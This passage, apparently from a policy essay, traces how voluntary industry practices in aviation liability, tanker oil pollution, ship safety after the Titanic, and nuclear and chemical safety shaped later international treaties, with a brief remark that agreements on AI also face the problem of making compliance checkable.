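| 30 December 2009 | First revision | 113,100 SDR | Threshold |
| 28 December 2019 | Second revision | 128,821 SDR | Threshold |
| 28 December 2024 | Third revision, in force now | 151,880 SDR (about US$202,500) | Threshold |

### A claim under the two-tier rule

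The Montreal Convention's amount, which airlines still print on tickets, is the point at which the airline gains an extra defence, not a maximum. Suppose an airliner crashes on a flight between Arden and Belmark, both parties to the Convention, and the family of a dead passenger proves damages of 500,000 SDR. That is about $667,000 at the October 2024 exchange rate given in ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024).

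The airline must pay the first 151,880 SDR, about $202,000, even if it did nothing wrong. It must also pay the remaining 348,120 SDR, about $464,000, unless it proves that the damage was not due to its negligence or that a third party was solely to blame. The family never has to prove negligence. If investigators never find out why the aircraft crashed, the airline will probably have to pay the whole sum, because it will struggle to prove that it was not negligent.

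The first tier covers only proven damages, so a family that proves damages of 90,000 SDR receives 90,000. If the passenger's negligence contributed to the damage, the court reduces the award proportionately, even within the first tier. The family with the larger claim would have received about $8,300 under the original Warsaw cap, unless it could prove wilful misconduct, and at most $75,000 under the 1966 agreement.

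### How close was the airlines' text to the treaty's?

IATA's 1995 *Intercarrier Agreement on Passenger Liability* contains only half of the two-tier rule. The airlines promised to waive the Warsaw cap, so that a court could award full compensation under the law of the passenger's home country. They kept all their defences, including Article 20(1), though each airline could choose to waive a defence up to a sum it chose.

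The other half is in a separate agreement that implements the first. Under IATA's text, an airline gives up the Article 20(1) defence for the first 100,000 SDR of each claim. With the approval of the governments concerned, it can set a lower figure on particular routes. It can also keep the old cap against claims by public social insurance bodies. Most of the airlines that signed the first agreement also signed the second.

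Article 21 of the Montreal Convention (*Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air*, 1999) adopts the same 100,000 SDR threshold and removes the options. Above the threshold, an airline has much the same kind of defence as before and still bears the burden of proof. Article 21 does not repeat the promise to apply the law of the passenger's home, but Article 33 addresses that problem by letting the family sue there in many cases. For an airline that had signed both agreements without exceptions, the treaty barely changed the basic rule on compensation.

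### What made the airlines move?

American pressure almost entirely explains the 1966 agreement. In 1955 governments had agreed on a limit of $16,600, and the airlines accepted more than four times as much within six months of the US notice. American pressure also had an effect in 1995, when a proposed limit of $350,000 was dropped between June and October after the US government objected. The US Department of Transportation helped the carriers communicate with each other and approved their agreements in February 1997. Competing airlines could not settle such terms in private, and the IATA text depended on government approvals.

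By then other countries were adding to the pressure from Washington. O'Toole wrote that they were threatening to break ranks unless there was a new international agreement, and reported in 1996 that IATA itself admitted the Warsaw Convention was in danger of collapse. The airlines had good reason to save it. The 1995 agreement opens by calling the Warsaw system "of great benefit to international air transportation" and its limits "grossly inadequate". Like the shipowners of 1921, the airlines faced increasingly varied national rules and offered more money to keep common ones.

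European Union law is a weaker explanation for the 1995 decision, because the EU adopted its regulation two years later. The regulation removed the cap for EU airlines and the Article 20 defence for the first 100,000 SDR. An order by the UK Government (1999) gave the same rules effect in British law. The prospect of European rules may have encouraged the airlines to sign, and the regulation made it harder for European carriers to go back. By the time states met in Montreal, the two-tier rule was already law for those carriers and a contract term for many others.

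Lawsuits probably mattered too, though there is less evidence for their influence. Families could overcome the cap by proving wilful misconduct, which encouraged them to spend years trying. Plaintiffs also challenged the ticket notices. In a 1987 brief, the Department of Justice argued that an airline could not rely on the cap without adequate notice, and criticised an appeals court for letting an airline keep it despite failing to use ten-point type. These lawsuits made the cap less useful to airlines, but years of litigation had not persuaded them to abandon it, and the timing in 1995 fits government pressure better.

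### What the treaty added

The 1995 agreement bound only airlines that signed it, and any of them could leave on twelve months' notice. Only an airline's government can withdraw from the Montreal Convention, and it must give 180 days' notice. Until the withdrawal takes effect, any contract term that gives passengers less than the treaty requires is void, though an airline may promise more. States must also make their airlines carry adequate insurance, which matters to a family suing a small carrier after a crash.

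Airlines cannot give a court jurisdiction over every carrier in the world by signing an agreement among themselves. The Warsaw Convention let a family sue in four places: where the airline was incorporated, where it had its main place of business, where it had sold the ticket, and at the destination. Article 33 of the Montreal Convention added the passenger's home country, if the airline flies and does business there, directly or through a partner. The US government had made this one of its main aims. The treaty also lets a family sue either the airline that sold the ticket or the partner that flew the aircraft, which the IATA agreements did not guarantee.

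The third addition was protection against inflation. ICAO reviews the amounts every five years. If prices have risen by more than 10 per cent since the last revision, it notifies the parties of new amounts, which take effect six months later unless a majority object within the first three months. Airlines could have included an inflation clause in their own agreements but didn't. Fixed sums can become badly outdated, as happened under the Hague Rules. Sturley notes that changing exchange rates eventually left their limit per package more than three times as high in some major maritime countries as in others. Lord Sumner had warned in 1923 that amending the rules would require new statutes in twenty or thirty countries.

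The airlines gained from the treaty too. Article 29 rules out punitive damages and applies the Convention's conditions to every claim for damages, whatever its legal basis. The US State Department reported support from carriers, manufacturers, victims' families and lawyers on both sides of aviation cases, which is rare for a liability treaty. Most of the airlines had already accepted the expensive part, so the remaining negotiation was largely about extending it and making it uniform.

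The Convention's coverage still has gaps. ICAO notified 140 states parties of the 2024 revision, according to Clyde & Co's *Montreal Convention Liability Limits* (2024), and about fifty ICAO members have not joined. The Convention does not cover a one-way flight from a party to a non-party, so a passenger's family may have to rely on an older treaty or on whatever the airline has voluntarily promised in its contract.

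### Paying for accidents and preventing them

The Hague Rules and the Montreal Convention are mainly about compensation, which is easier to standardise than accident prevention. States can agree on a sum of money without agreeing on how often an airline should inspect an engine. They don't even have to agree on what a life is worth, because the Montreal Convention sets the conditions of liability and mostly leaves the calculation of damages to national law. Insurers can price the risk. Tanker owners used the same approach when they set up compensation schemes for oil spills.

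Compensation rules are also easier to enforce than safety rules. A family that hasn't been paid knows it and has a strong reason to sue in a court that already exists. An airline's failure to maintain its aircraft may stay hidden until one crashes, so a maintenance rule needs inspectors who can find the failure beforehand and technical standards that someone keeps up to date. The threat of liability may make companies more careful, but insurance spreads much of the cost, and a treaty that guarantees payment after a crash doesn't specify how to prevent crashes.

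## What happened when tanker owners acted before governments did?

Between 1964 and 1971, oil companies and tanker owners voluntarily adopted a working method called load on top, which kept oil out of the sea on ordinary voyages. They also set up two agreements, TOVALOP and CRISTAL, which paid for pollution damage after accidents. Treaties later covered both prevention and compensation, but governments found it much harder to turn load on top into a rule that ships obeyed.

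### How load on top worked

After a tanker delivers its crude oil, some still clings to its tanks. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts this residue at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. The empty ship needs weight to stay stable, so the crew fills about a third of the cargo tanks with sea water, known as ballast, which mixes with the oil. Crews could not pump this dirty water into the next loading port without polluting it, so they washed the tanks on the way and dumped the washings overboard, which was the cheapest way to get rid of them. Tankers discharged a million tons of oil or more each year, and Mitchell estimates that these deliberate discharges put twice as much oil into the sea as accidents did.

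Governments had already tried to stop ships from polluting the sea with oil. In 1954 a conference hosted by Britain in London adopted the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil, which banned ships from discharging oily mixtures (water with at least 100 parts of oil per million), generally within 50 miles of land. The convention took effect in 1958 but did not prevent the pollution. A second conference, in 1962, widened the standard zone to 100 miles and banned large new ships from discharging such mixtures almost anywhere. Brockis's 1967 paper from British Petroleum (BP), *Preventing oil pollution of the sea*, explains that the major oil companies set up a voluntary procedure because they expected legal remedies to be slow and difficult. BP had been using the procedure since mid-1964, almost three years before the 1962 amendments took effect.

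The procedure has five steps:

1. After unloading, the crew chooses one cargo tank as the "slop tank".
2. They wash the tanks that will hold clean ballast and pump the oily washings into the slop tank.
3. The washings settle, with oil at the top, water at the bottom and a mixed layer between them.
4. The crew pumps the water into the sea from the bottom of the tank and stops when the mixed layer gets close to the outlet. They may repeat this several times.
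5. At the loading port, they load fresh crude on top of the remaining oil and deliver both together.

According to Brockis, usually no more than about one ton of oil escaped per voyage. However, the method left some sea water in the slop tank. The water took up space that could have held oil and roughly doubled the cargo's salt, which can corrode refinery equipment. The companies made arrangements so that the operators of chartered tankers would not lose money.

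Brockis estimated that companies used load on top for three-quarters of the 620 million tons of crude oil shipped each year, and that this kept over 1.5 million tons a year out of the sea. He estimated that ships not using it still discharged about half a million tons a year. He calculated these figures from assumptions, including a recovery rate close to BP's own, not from measurements of oil in the sea. A 1975 law article, *Toward Compatible International and Domestic Regimes of Civil Liability for Oil Pollution*, still put pollution from the tanker trade at over two million metric tons a year. The trade had grown by then, and the article's figure may cover more than tank washings, but it suggests that load on top was working less well than the industry had hoped.

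### Writing the method into law

In October 1969 governments amended the 1954 convention to fit the companies' method. The Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* (1969) lists the new conditions. A tanker could discharge oil only while under way and more than 50 miles from land. It could release no more than 60 litres per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over the whole ballast voyage. Ballast clean enough to leave no visible trace of oil on the water was exempt.

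The record book required by the amendments follows the steps of load on top, although the amendments do not name the method. A tanker's officers had to enter how much polluted water they had moved to the slop tank, how long it had settled, and where the boundary between the oil and water layers lay when they began and finished pumping.

The limit on the total was by far the strictest. It allowed a tanker that carries 100,000 tons to discharge 1/15,000 of that amount, or just under 7 tons, compared with the 400 tons that its crew might otherwise have discharged. Under the 60-litre limit alone, the crew could have legally discharged all 400 tons by spreading them over roughly 7,500 miles.

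Mitchell reports that oil companies played a major role in proposing these limits because they thought the earlier rules were impossible to comply with. They especially liked the limit on total discharge because they owned the cargo, and the limit forced independent tanker owners to save oil that would otherwise go overboard. The industry also preferred discharge limits to compulsory equipment, which would cost more. Brockis had already argued that, because of load on top, crude-loading ports did not need to build the facilities for receiving oily water that the 1962 amendments required.

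Governments did not make the new limits binding until 20 January 1978, according to the Sri Lanka Navy's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954), a text of the convention with its later amendments.

### Why ships could break the rules unseen

A patrol aircraft could spot a slick, but its crew would struggle to show how many litres a ship had released per mile, and the ship's own officers filled in the record book. Even with good evidence, only the ship's flag state, the country where its owner had registered it, could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre limit. The 1969 amendments required that government to investigate a report and to prosecute if it thought the evidence sufficient. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, could recommend better procedures but had no enforcement powers, as the U.S. Naval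 Institute (1991) pointed out.

The limit on the total could, in principle, be checked in port, because a tanker that arrived to load with completely clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its washings at sea. But the inspectors had to be in the oil-exporting countries, which probably cared less about oil on European beaches than European countries did. The industry made some effort to check for itself. In 1973 two trade bodies, the International Chamber of Shipping and the Oil Companies International Marine Forum, published *Monitoring of load-on-top*, a ten-page guide for terminals.

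### Equipment that inspectors could see

States adopted the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) in 1973 and modified it by a protocol in 1978. It kept limits on discharges but also required tankers to carry equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, which keeps it away from the cargo oil. Crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with jets of crude oil instead of sea water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

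Crude oil washing was another industry practice that became law. In *Crude Oil Washing*, a paper from BP's shipping company, Barker and Allsop (1981) explain that the practice became standard on very large tankers because it reduced the time spent washing tanks with water. It also left much less oil to retain on board. The 1978 conference accepted crude oil washing as an alternative to segregated ballast.

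Segregated ballast had much less support from the industry. Mitchell puts its cost at $5 million per tanker, plus $1,500 per voyage, whereas careful use of the older procedures could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules and agreed to them largely to avoid a more expensive American proposal for double hulls.

*Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) describes a change of leadership behind the stronger treaty, MARPOL. Britain, which had led the earlier efforts, had a fairly mild commitment to environmental protection and moderate influence. The United States wanted much stricter protection, had far more power to get it, and had over fifteen years' experience of policies that Mitchell calls failures. According to Bahrain's Legislation and Legal Opinion Commission, MARPOL's rules on oil entered into force on 2 October 1983 and replaced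 the 1954 convention among the countries that had joined MARPOL.

In *Regime design matters*, Mitchell (1994) found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the rule that owners install equipment than with the rule that operators limit their discharges. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and he judged that owners and operators had strong economic incentives to break them. He therefore attributed the difference to the rules' design.

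Inspectors in any port could see whether a tanker had the equipment, and they could check a new ship during construction. A state that found a violation could prosecute or detain the ship, which would earn nothing while detained. An owner usually decided about equipment only once, whereas a captain could break the discharge rule on any voyage.

The industry had supported the discharge limits and opposed the equipment, but its support did not lead to good compliance with the limits, even though following them could save valuable oil. One likely reason is that the savings went to whoever owned the oil. Independent tanker owners carrying someone else's cargo had to do the extra work without necessarily sharing the benefit.

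Compliance with an equipment rule does not prove that less oil reached the sea. Segregated ballast keeps oil and ballast water apart, but crude oil washing still depends on the crew doing it properly. Governments also kept and tightened the discharge rules. Under MARPOL's later limits, which Ship Inspection's *Under what conditions may oil or oily mixtures be discharged* summarises, a tanker must have a working system that monitors its discharges and may release no more than 30 litres of oil per mile. For tankers delivered after 1979, the total also may not exceed 1/30,000 of the cargo. The comparison is still good evidence that a safety rule works better when outsiders can check compliance. Agreements on AI also face the problem of making compliance checkable.

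### Who would pay for the *Torrey Canyon*?

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on the Seven Stones reef, between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End in south-west England. It was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. Britain and France sued the owners for $22 million and settled for $7.2 million. In *Oil Pollution Settlement*, Senator Muskie (1969) told the US Senate that Britain alone was estimated to have spent more than the settlement on cleaning up.

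In a speech printed in *Special Session to Commemorate the 1971 Fund* (Maura, 2015), Rosalie Balkin, a former head of IMO's legal division, said that most national laws required victims to identify who was responsible for a spill and prove that person's fault. This could be extremely difficult if the accident happened on the high seas. As sponsor state, Britain asked IMO, then under an earlier name, to take up the subject. The agency set up a legal body to draft a treaty. The CMI, which had revised the Hague Rules, helped with a study by a sub-committee under the British judge Lord Devlin.

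In December 1968 the tanker industry established a body, now called ITOPF, to run the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). Owners signed the agreement on 7 January 1969, according to *Fighting sea pollution by hydrocarbons. Legal aspects*. The agreement took effect on 6 October, seven weeks before states adopted their treaty. Each owner promised to clean up after a spill or compensate governments that did so. By 1977 the agreement covered 98% of the "Free World" tanker fleet, according to ITOPF's 1977 paper *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going*.

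In 1971 the oil companies set up the Contract Regarding an Interim Supplement to Tanker Liability for Oil Pollution (CRISTAL), which added a second layer of compensation for spills that cost more than the tanker owner would pay. The treaties have the same two layers.

| | TOVALOP | Civil Liability Convention | CRISTAL | Fund Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Tanker owner | Tanker owner, with compulsory insurance | Oil companies that join | Oil companies that receive oil in member states |
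| What it pays for | At first, cleaning up | Pollution damage without proof of fault, up to a limit | Damage above the owner's share | Damage above the owner's share |
| Date agreed | 7 January 1969 | 29 November 1969 | January 1971 | 18 December 1971 |
| Start or entry into force | 6 October 1969 | 1975 | 1971 | 16 October 1978 |
| End or replacement | Ended 20 February 1997 | 1992 version in force 30 May 1996 | Ended 20 February 1997 | 1992 version in force 30 May 1996 |

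The treaties' dates come from the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* (1971), Jacobsson (2006) in *Compensation Regime Developments*, and the *Explanatory Note* (2025) from the IOPC Funds, the bodies that pay the treaties' second layer of compensation.

In their final years, the private agreements offered substantial sums. Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution* sets out the terms that applied from 1994. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, CRISTAL paid only after the owner's side had covered 42.9 million SDR in claims. It could then add up to 51 million SDR, bringing the total to about 93.9 million.

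Victims were still in a weaker position than under a treaty. CRISTAL paid only if a member company owned the oil, or if the contract treated a member as its owner. The contract created obligations only to members, so a fisherman with ruined nets could ask for money but apparently had no contractual right to it. Any member could leave on six months' notice. The Civil Liability Convention, by contrast, required states to make shipowners liable and insured, and the Fund Convention required oil companies to contribute.

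### Did the private schemes fill a gap or cause a delay?

The Fund Convention entered into force more than eleven years after the *Torrey Canyon* spill. By then, ITOPF's staff had attended 44 spills from member tankers in 25 countries. At the 2015 session, ITOPF's managing director, Karen Purnell, described TOVALOP and CRISTAL as interim plans that became the basis of the two conventions. CRISTAL's original name included the word "Interim", which supports her description of the plans as interim, although the companies had dropped the word by the 1990s.

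Her claim that the schemes were the basis of the treaties calls for some caution, because tanker owners founded the body she ran. Balkin, speaking at the same event, credited Britain's request and Devlin's study and did not mention the schemes. The industry and the treaty drafters worked on the same problem at the same time, and each influenced the other. Before the Fund Convention entered into force, the oil companies agreed to change CRISTAL so that it offered much the same compensation as the treaty proposed.

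TOVALOP's private money may have let governments put off ratifying the Civil Liability Convention, but slow ratification is too common for the dates to prove it. Coverage of 98% of the fleet must have made a treaty seem less urgent, and the United States had still not joined the Convention in 1977. But 32 countries had ratified by that year, even though TOVALOP already covered nearly every tanker they were likely to deal with. The Convention took about six years to enter into force, less time than the 1969 amendments on discharges. A later treaty on hazardous cargoes, closely modelled on the oil regime, had still not entered into force in 2015, which Balkin attributed partly to its complexity.

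By 1994 CRISTAL may even have made ratification easier. When the Fund charged a member company for a spill of oil that a member owned, CRISTAL refunded the charge up to the scheme's limits. This spread some of the treaty's cost across the scheme's members, including companies in countries that had not ratified, so the treaty cost oil companies in ratifying countries less.

The schemes' influence on the content of the treaties is harder to judge. Tanker owners kept a limit on their liability, which protected them from the largest claims. But they had to accept compulsory insurance and liability without proof of fault, and the oil companies had to pay into the Fund. The treaties went well beyond TOVALOP's original promise to pay for clean-up. There is more reason to suspect that the industry shaped the law in its own favour in the case of load on top. Oil companies helped to propose discharge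 limits that they preferred to equipment rules, and governments did not settle the equipment rules until 1978. That looks like partial pre-emption, although load on top probably kept a good deal of oil out of the sea in the meantime.

Some ports had made TOVALOP partly compulsory by asking for its certificate before they let a tanker load or unload. In a 1996 circular, the UK P&I Club, a mutual insurer of shipowners, warned that these ports would have to ask instead for the certificates that flag states issued under the Civil Liability Convention. The private certificates ended with the two schemes on 20 February 1997. From then on, according to The Swedish Club's *Rule 33 Membership of ITOPF*, victims of tanker spills had to rely on the treaties. ITOPF continued as a source of technical advice.

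Tanker owners had let the schemes lapse because they no longer thought them necessary or worth the cost, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover*. But TOVALOP had covered spills in countries outside the Civil Liability Convention, where owners might otherwise have owed nothing. The insurer Sedgwick Energy & Marine warned that nobody was sure what would happen in those countries, and that finding out would probably take several months and a number of spills.

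## What does a shared disaster change?

Disasters have had uneven effects on treaty-making. The *Torrey Canyon* spill soon led to a treaty on oil pollution, but governments extended the Geneva rules to civilians only after a second world war. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and governments signed a treaty on safety at sea 21 months later. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, they adopted two treaties within five months. The gas leak at Bhopal in December 1984 killed more people outright than the *Titanic* and Chernobyl accidents combined, yet a convention followed only after eight and a half years, and few states have joined it.

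### What the steamship lines had promised

In October 1854 an American mail steamer, the *Arctic*, collided with a French ship in thick fog off Newfoundland, and more than 300 people died. Matthew Fontaine Maury, a US naval officer and oceanographer, responded with a plan for one-way steamer lanes across the Atlantic, but nobody put it into effect for decades. *The International Ice Patrol* (Khan, 2017) reports that the five principal transatlantic steamship companies agreed to follow fixed tracks in 1898, at the prompting of the US Navy's Hydrographic Office. The agreement was private and voluntary, and as late as 1960 only 25 companies belonged to it. The *Andrea Doria* and the *Stockholm* collided on the North Atlantic route in 1956, and neither ship's owner had joined.

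The *Titanic* followed the agreed track. Her owner, the White Star Line, expected captains to generally keep to the lanes and to explain any departure at the end of the voyage, according to the Titanic Inquiry Project's *British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry*. It always approved departures made for safety. On the morning of 14 April 1912, the Titanic Inquiry Project records, the captain received a radio message that other ships had seen icebergs and field ice at 42° north two days earlier. At 11.40 that night the ship struck an iceberg about 16 nautical miles south of that latitude. She sank less than three hours later, and more than 1,500 people died.

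The lanes were meant partly to keep ships away from ice. But they were fixed and ice drifts, so a captain could stay in the lane his company had promised to use and still meet an iceberg.

The lifeboat rules that applied to the *Titanic* were legally binding but badly out of date. A ship of 10,000 tons or more had to carry sixteen boats under davits, the small cranes that swing a boat over the side. The *Titanic* measured 46,328 tons. Because it was an emigrant ship, it needed extra capacity, for a total of 9,625 cubic feet of boats and rafts, according to the Titanic Inquiry Project. No rule required a place for everyone on board. US Senate investigators counted places for 1,176 people on a ship carrying about 2,200.

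That was still more than British law required, as an executive of White Star's parent company told the senators. Khan reports that the original plan was for 48 lifeboats. The number fell to 16 during construction because more boats would have spoiled the ship's appearance, taken up deck space and perhaps frightened passengers.

The Board of Trade, the British ministry that wrote the rules, could have acted in time. Nearly a year before the disaster, its advisers recommended 24 boats under davits for ships of 45,000 tons, but it did nothing about their report, as an MP complained in a May 1912 debate recorded in Hansard. Lord Mersey, who led the British inquiry, gravely censured the Board for failing to update its rules, according to Hansard that October. The company had treated a weak legal minimum for lifeboats as good enough, and the voluntary standard it followed on routes, where there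 was no law, was also inadequate.

### The convention of January 1914

The companies acted first, and within weeks every major North Atlantic line had promised lifeboats for all in newspaper advertisements. The US Navy sent two cruisers to look for ice and warn passing ships, and in 1913 the Board of Trade and the British transatlantic lines shared the cost of a patrol by a steam trawler, the *Scotia*.

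The shipping companies unanimously supported an ice patrol, but they were less keen on moving their routes south unless ice had reached the northern ones. Khan calculates that the detour would have added only about two hours to the voyage of a ship as fast as the *Titanic*.

Britain became the sponsor state, although it had resisted international rules for much of the late nineteenth century. It had preferred to write its own rules and invite other countries to accept them. The conference opened in London on 12 November 1913, and its members signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) on 20 January 1914.

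Industry was well represented inside the national delegations. *Internationell konvention rörande betryggande av säkerheten för människoliv till sjöss* (1914), published in Sweden's treaty series, Sveriges överenskommelser med främmande makter, lists the head of the Holland America Line among the Dutch delegates. The American delegation included a shipbuilder and a shipping company's vice-president. Sir Norman Hill attended for Britain and Louis Franck for Belgium, and both later helped produce the Hague Rules on cargo.

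Article 40 of the convention set the basic principle that a ship must never carry more people than its lifeboats and rafts could hold. Governments had to apply this to existing ships by 1 July 1915, though they could relax the details where applying them strictly was impracticable or unreasonable. Ships with fifty or more people on board generally needed a radio. At night, a captain who learned of ice on or near his course had to slow down or steer well clear of it. The convention also made the ice patrol permanent. It invited the United States to run the service and divided the cost among thirteen governments, with Britain paying 30% and the United States, Germany and France 15% each.

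The conference was much more cautious about routes. A British memorandum offered governments three options. They could leave routes to the companies, as before. They could force shipping lines outside the 1898 agreement to follow the agreed tracks. Or they could themselves prescribe the tracks and take responsibility for enforcing them.

The conference chose a slightly stronger version of the first. Article 13 left companies responsible for choosing their routes but required governments to make them publish those routes. Governments also promised to use their influence to get other owners to follow the main companies' tracks as far as possible. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* overstates this by saying owners were "compelled" to follow the tracks.

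Khan traces the restraint to the old principles that the high seas were free, that a captain chose his own course, and that only the flag state had authority over a ship at sea. Enforcement was probably a practical reason too, because an inspector could count lifeboats at the quay, just as later inspectors could look for a tanker's ballast tanks, but nobody in 1914 could watch a ship's course across the Atlantic.

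### What the war stopped

Governments had until 31 December 1914 to ratify. By then Europe was at war, and only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden had done so. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, attached a note reserving the right to delay enforcing some provisions until the fighting ended.

UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, an entry in its treaty database, gives 1 July 1915 as the date of entry into force, but Khan writes that the convention never entered into force. The two accounts are closer than they look, because Khan accepts that, on its wording, the convention should have bound the five states that ratified it. He found no sign, however, that anyone treated it as binding. Applying it to those five alone would have made little sense for the ice patrol, since they were due to pay only 39% of the cost.

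Much of the convention took effect anyway. Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries issued extensive regulations based on it, and about two-thirds of the US Seamen's Act of March 1915 concerns lifesaving equipment and the manning of lifeboats. Khan therefore describes the convention as an early example of soft law. The term fits for governments, which could choose whether to follow the convention, but shipping companies had to obey the new national laws that applied to them. The United States continued the ice patrol in 1915 and 1916 without a treaty in force, suspended it for two years after joining the war, and resumed it in 1919.

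States replaced the 1914 text with a second convention in 1929, which entered into force in 1933, 21 years after the sinking. Further versions followed in 1948, 1960 and 1974. The disaster exposed weak rules on both lifeboats and routes, but the lifeboat rules became binding far sooner. In 1948 governments agreed to do everything in their power to make ships keep to the recognised tracks where these converged. Khan dates the full acceptance of routing as a subject for international law to a 1972 convention on preventing collisions, when the companies' voluntary agreement was more than seventy years old.

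### Binding the states that stay silent

Each new version of SOLAS soon fell behind the ships it regulated. Under the 1960 convention, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had expressly accepted it. Many governments blocked changes they didn't object to because they never got round to accepting them.

The 1974 convention reversed the effect of doing nothing. According to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, an amendment enters into force on a set date unless an agreed number of parties object before then. The procedure, called tacit acceptance, usually works like this for the technical rules:

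1. The parties adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority of those voting in IMO's safety committee.
2. Every party then has a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise the parties are deemed to have accepted it, and six months later it binds all of them except those that objected.

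SOLAS has 168 parties, according to The National Archives, so defeating an amendment by numbers alone would take 57 objections. Suppose the parties adopt a stronger standard for the hooks that hold a lifeboat, and forty governments don't reply because their transport ministries are busy. The 1974 rule binds those forty to the change, whereas their silence would have counted against it under the 1960 rule.

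This procedure is consistent with the principle that a treaty binds only states that consent, because a state consents to the procedure when it ratifies the convention and can still refuse a particular amendment by objecting in time. But it weakens national parliaments, which may never vote on a technical rule that binds their country. A small government with few maritime experts can also become bound by a change it barely examined. States accepted these drawbacks only for technical matters, and amendments to the convention's main articles still need express acceptance.

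Tacit acceptance is useful to an industry whose technology changes quickly, because its engineers can propose a better standard without asking governments to negotiate and ratify a new treaty. But it speeds up only the changes made after states have agreed on a convention that contains the procedure. For SOLAS, that agreement did not come until 1974, and the convention took six more years to enter into force.

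### Five months after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Other governments' most immediate complaint was that nobody had warned them.

On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international body for civil nuclear energy, adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others without delay if an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. It entered into force a month later. The second convention sets out how a state can ask for help after an accident and how others should respond. It entered into force in February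 1987.

Governments could move so fast because most of the drafting was already done. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Government experts turned these into treaty texts in about four weeks in the summer of 1986. The guidelines had existed for more than a year without becoming binding, so the Chernobyl disaster clearly mattered too.

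The conventions also required little of states. A state asked for help must reply promptly but can decline, and neither convention requires governments to make reactors safer. Both follow the third route from promise to treaty, in which soft law becomes binding, and both began with an intergovernmental body rather than with industry. A ministry ran the Soviet plant, so there was no private owner whose promises could have become law.

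### The operators' inspections and the treaty of 1994

The nuclear industry had started to inspect itself before Chernobyl, but only in some countries. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, watch how a plant operates, compare it with the best practice elsewhere, and report to the plant's managers in confidence. INPO cannot close a reactor. Its influence comes largely from the federal regulator's power to do so and from the utilities' shared knowledge that one company's accident could ruin the business for all of them.

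Chernobyl gave operators in other countries the same reason to watch each other. In May 1989 they met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises confidential peer reviews. Its members included companies and state bodies on both sides of the Cold War, so a Western engineer could look inside a Soviet-designed plant without either government having to concede a right of inspection to the other.

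A treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves took much longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in October 1996. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Parties must have an independent regulator, a licensing system and emergency plans. The convention sets out principles and leaves detailed technical standards to each country.

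Enforcement relies on reporting and peer review. Every three years or so, each government writes a report on how it has met its obligations. The other parties read it, send questions and discuss it at a meeting. The discussions are confidential, and the convention provides no penalty for a poor report. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, obligation is high, but precision and delegation are low.

There is little evidence that the operators' practice became treaty law, although INPO, WANO and the convention all depend on criticism by peers. The convention does not mention either body. Under it, governments review each other's written reports, whereas the operators' teams inspect plants in person. The IAEA had also been sending its own safety review teams to power stations since the early 1980s, so the negotiators already had a public model. The convention's substantive duties closely follow a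 set of safety principles that the IAEA published in 1993.

The operators may have influenced what the negotiators thought was workable, and the operators' reviews may have made it easier for governments to leave plant inspections out of the treaty. Both effects are less well documented than the link between load on top and the 1969 oil amendments.

The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan did not make the convention much stricter. Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have required countries to upgrade existing reactors to limit the release of radioactive material in an accident. The United States and some other countries with many reactors opposed it, and in February 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

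### What the chemical industry promised after Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, about forty tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The gas killed thousands of people in the crowded districts nearby. The Indian government eventually counted more than 5,000 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher.

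The Canadian chemical industry's association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, followed in 1988. To stay in the association, American companies had to sign up to codes of practice on subjects such as process safety, pollution prevention and emergency planning with local residents. But the association did not require outside audits in the programme's first decade, so a company could sign up without doing much.

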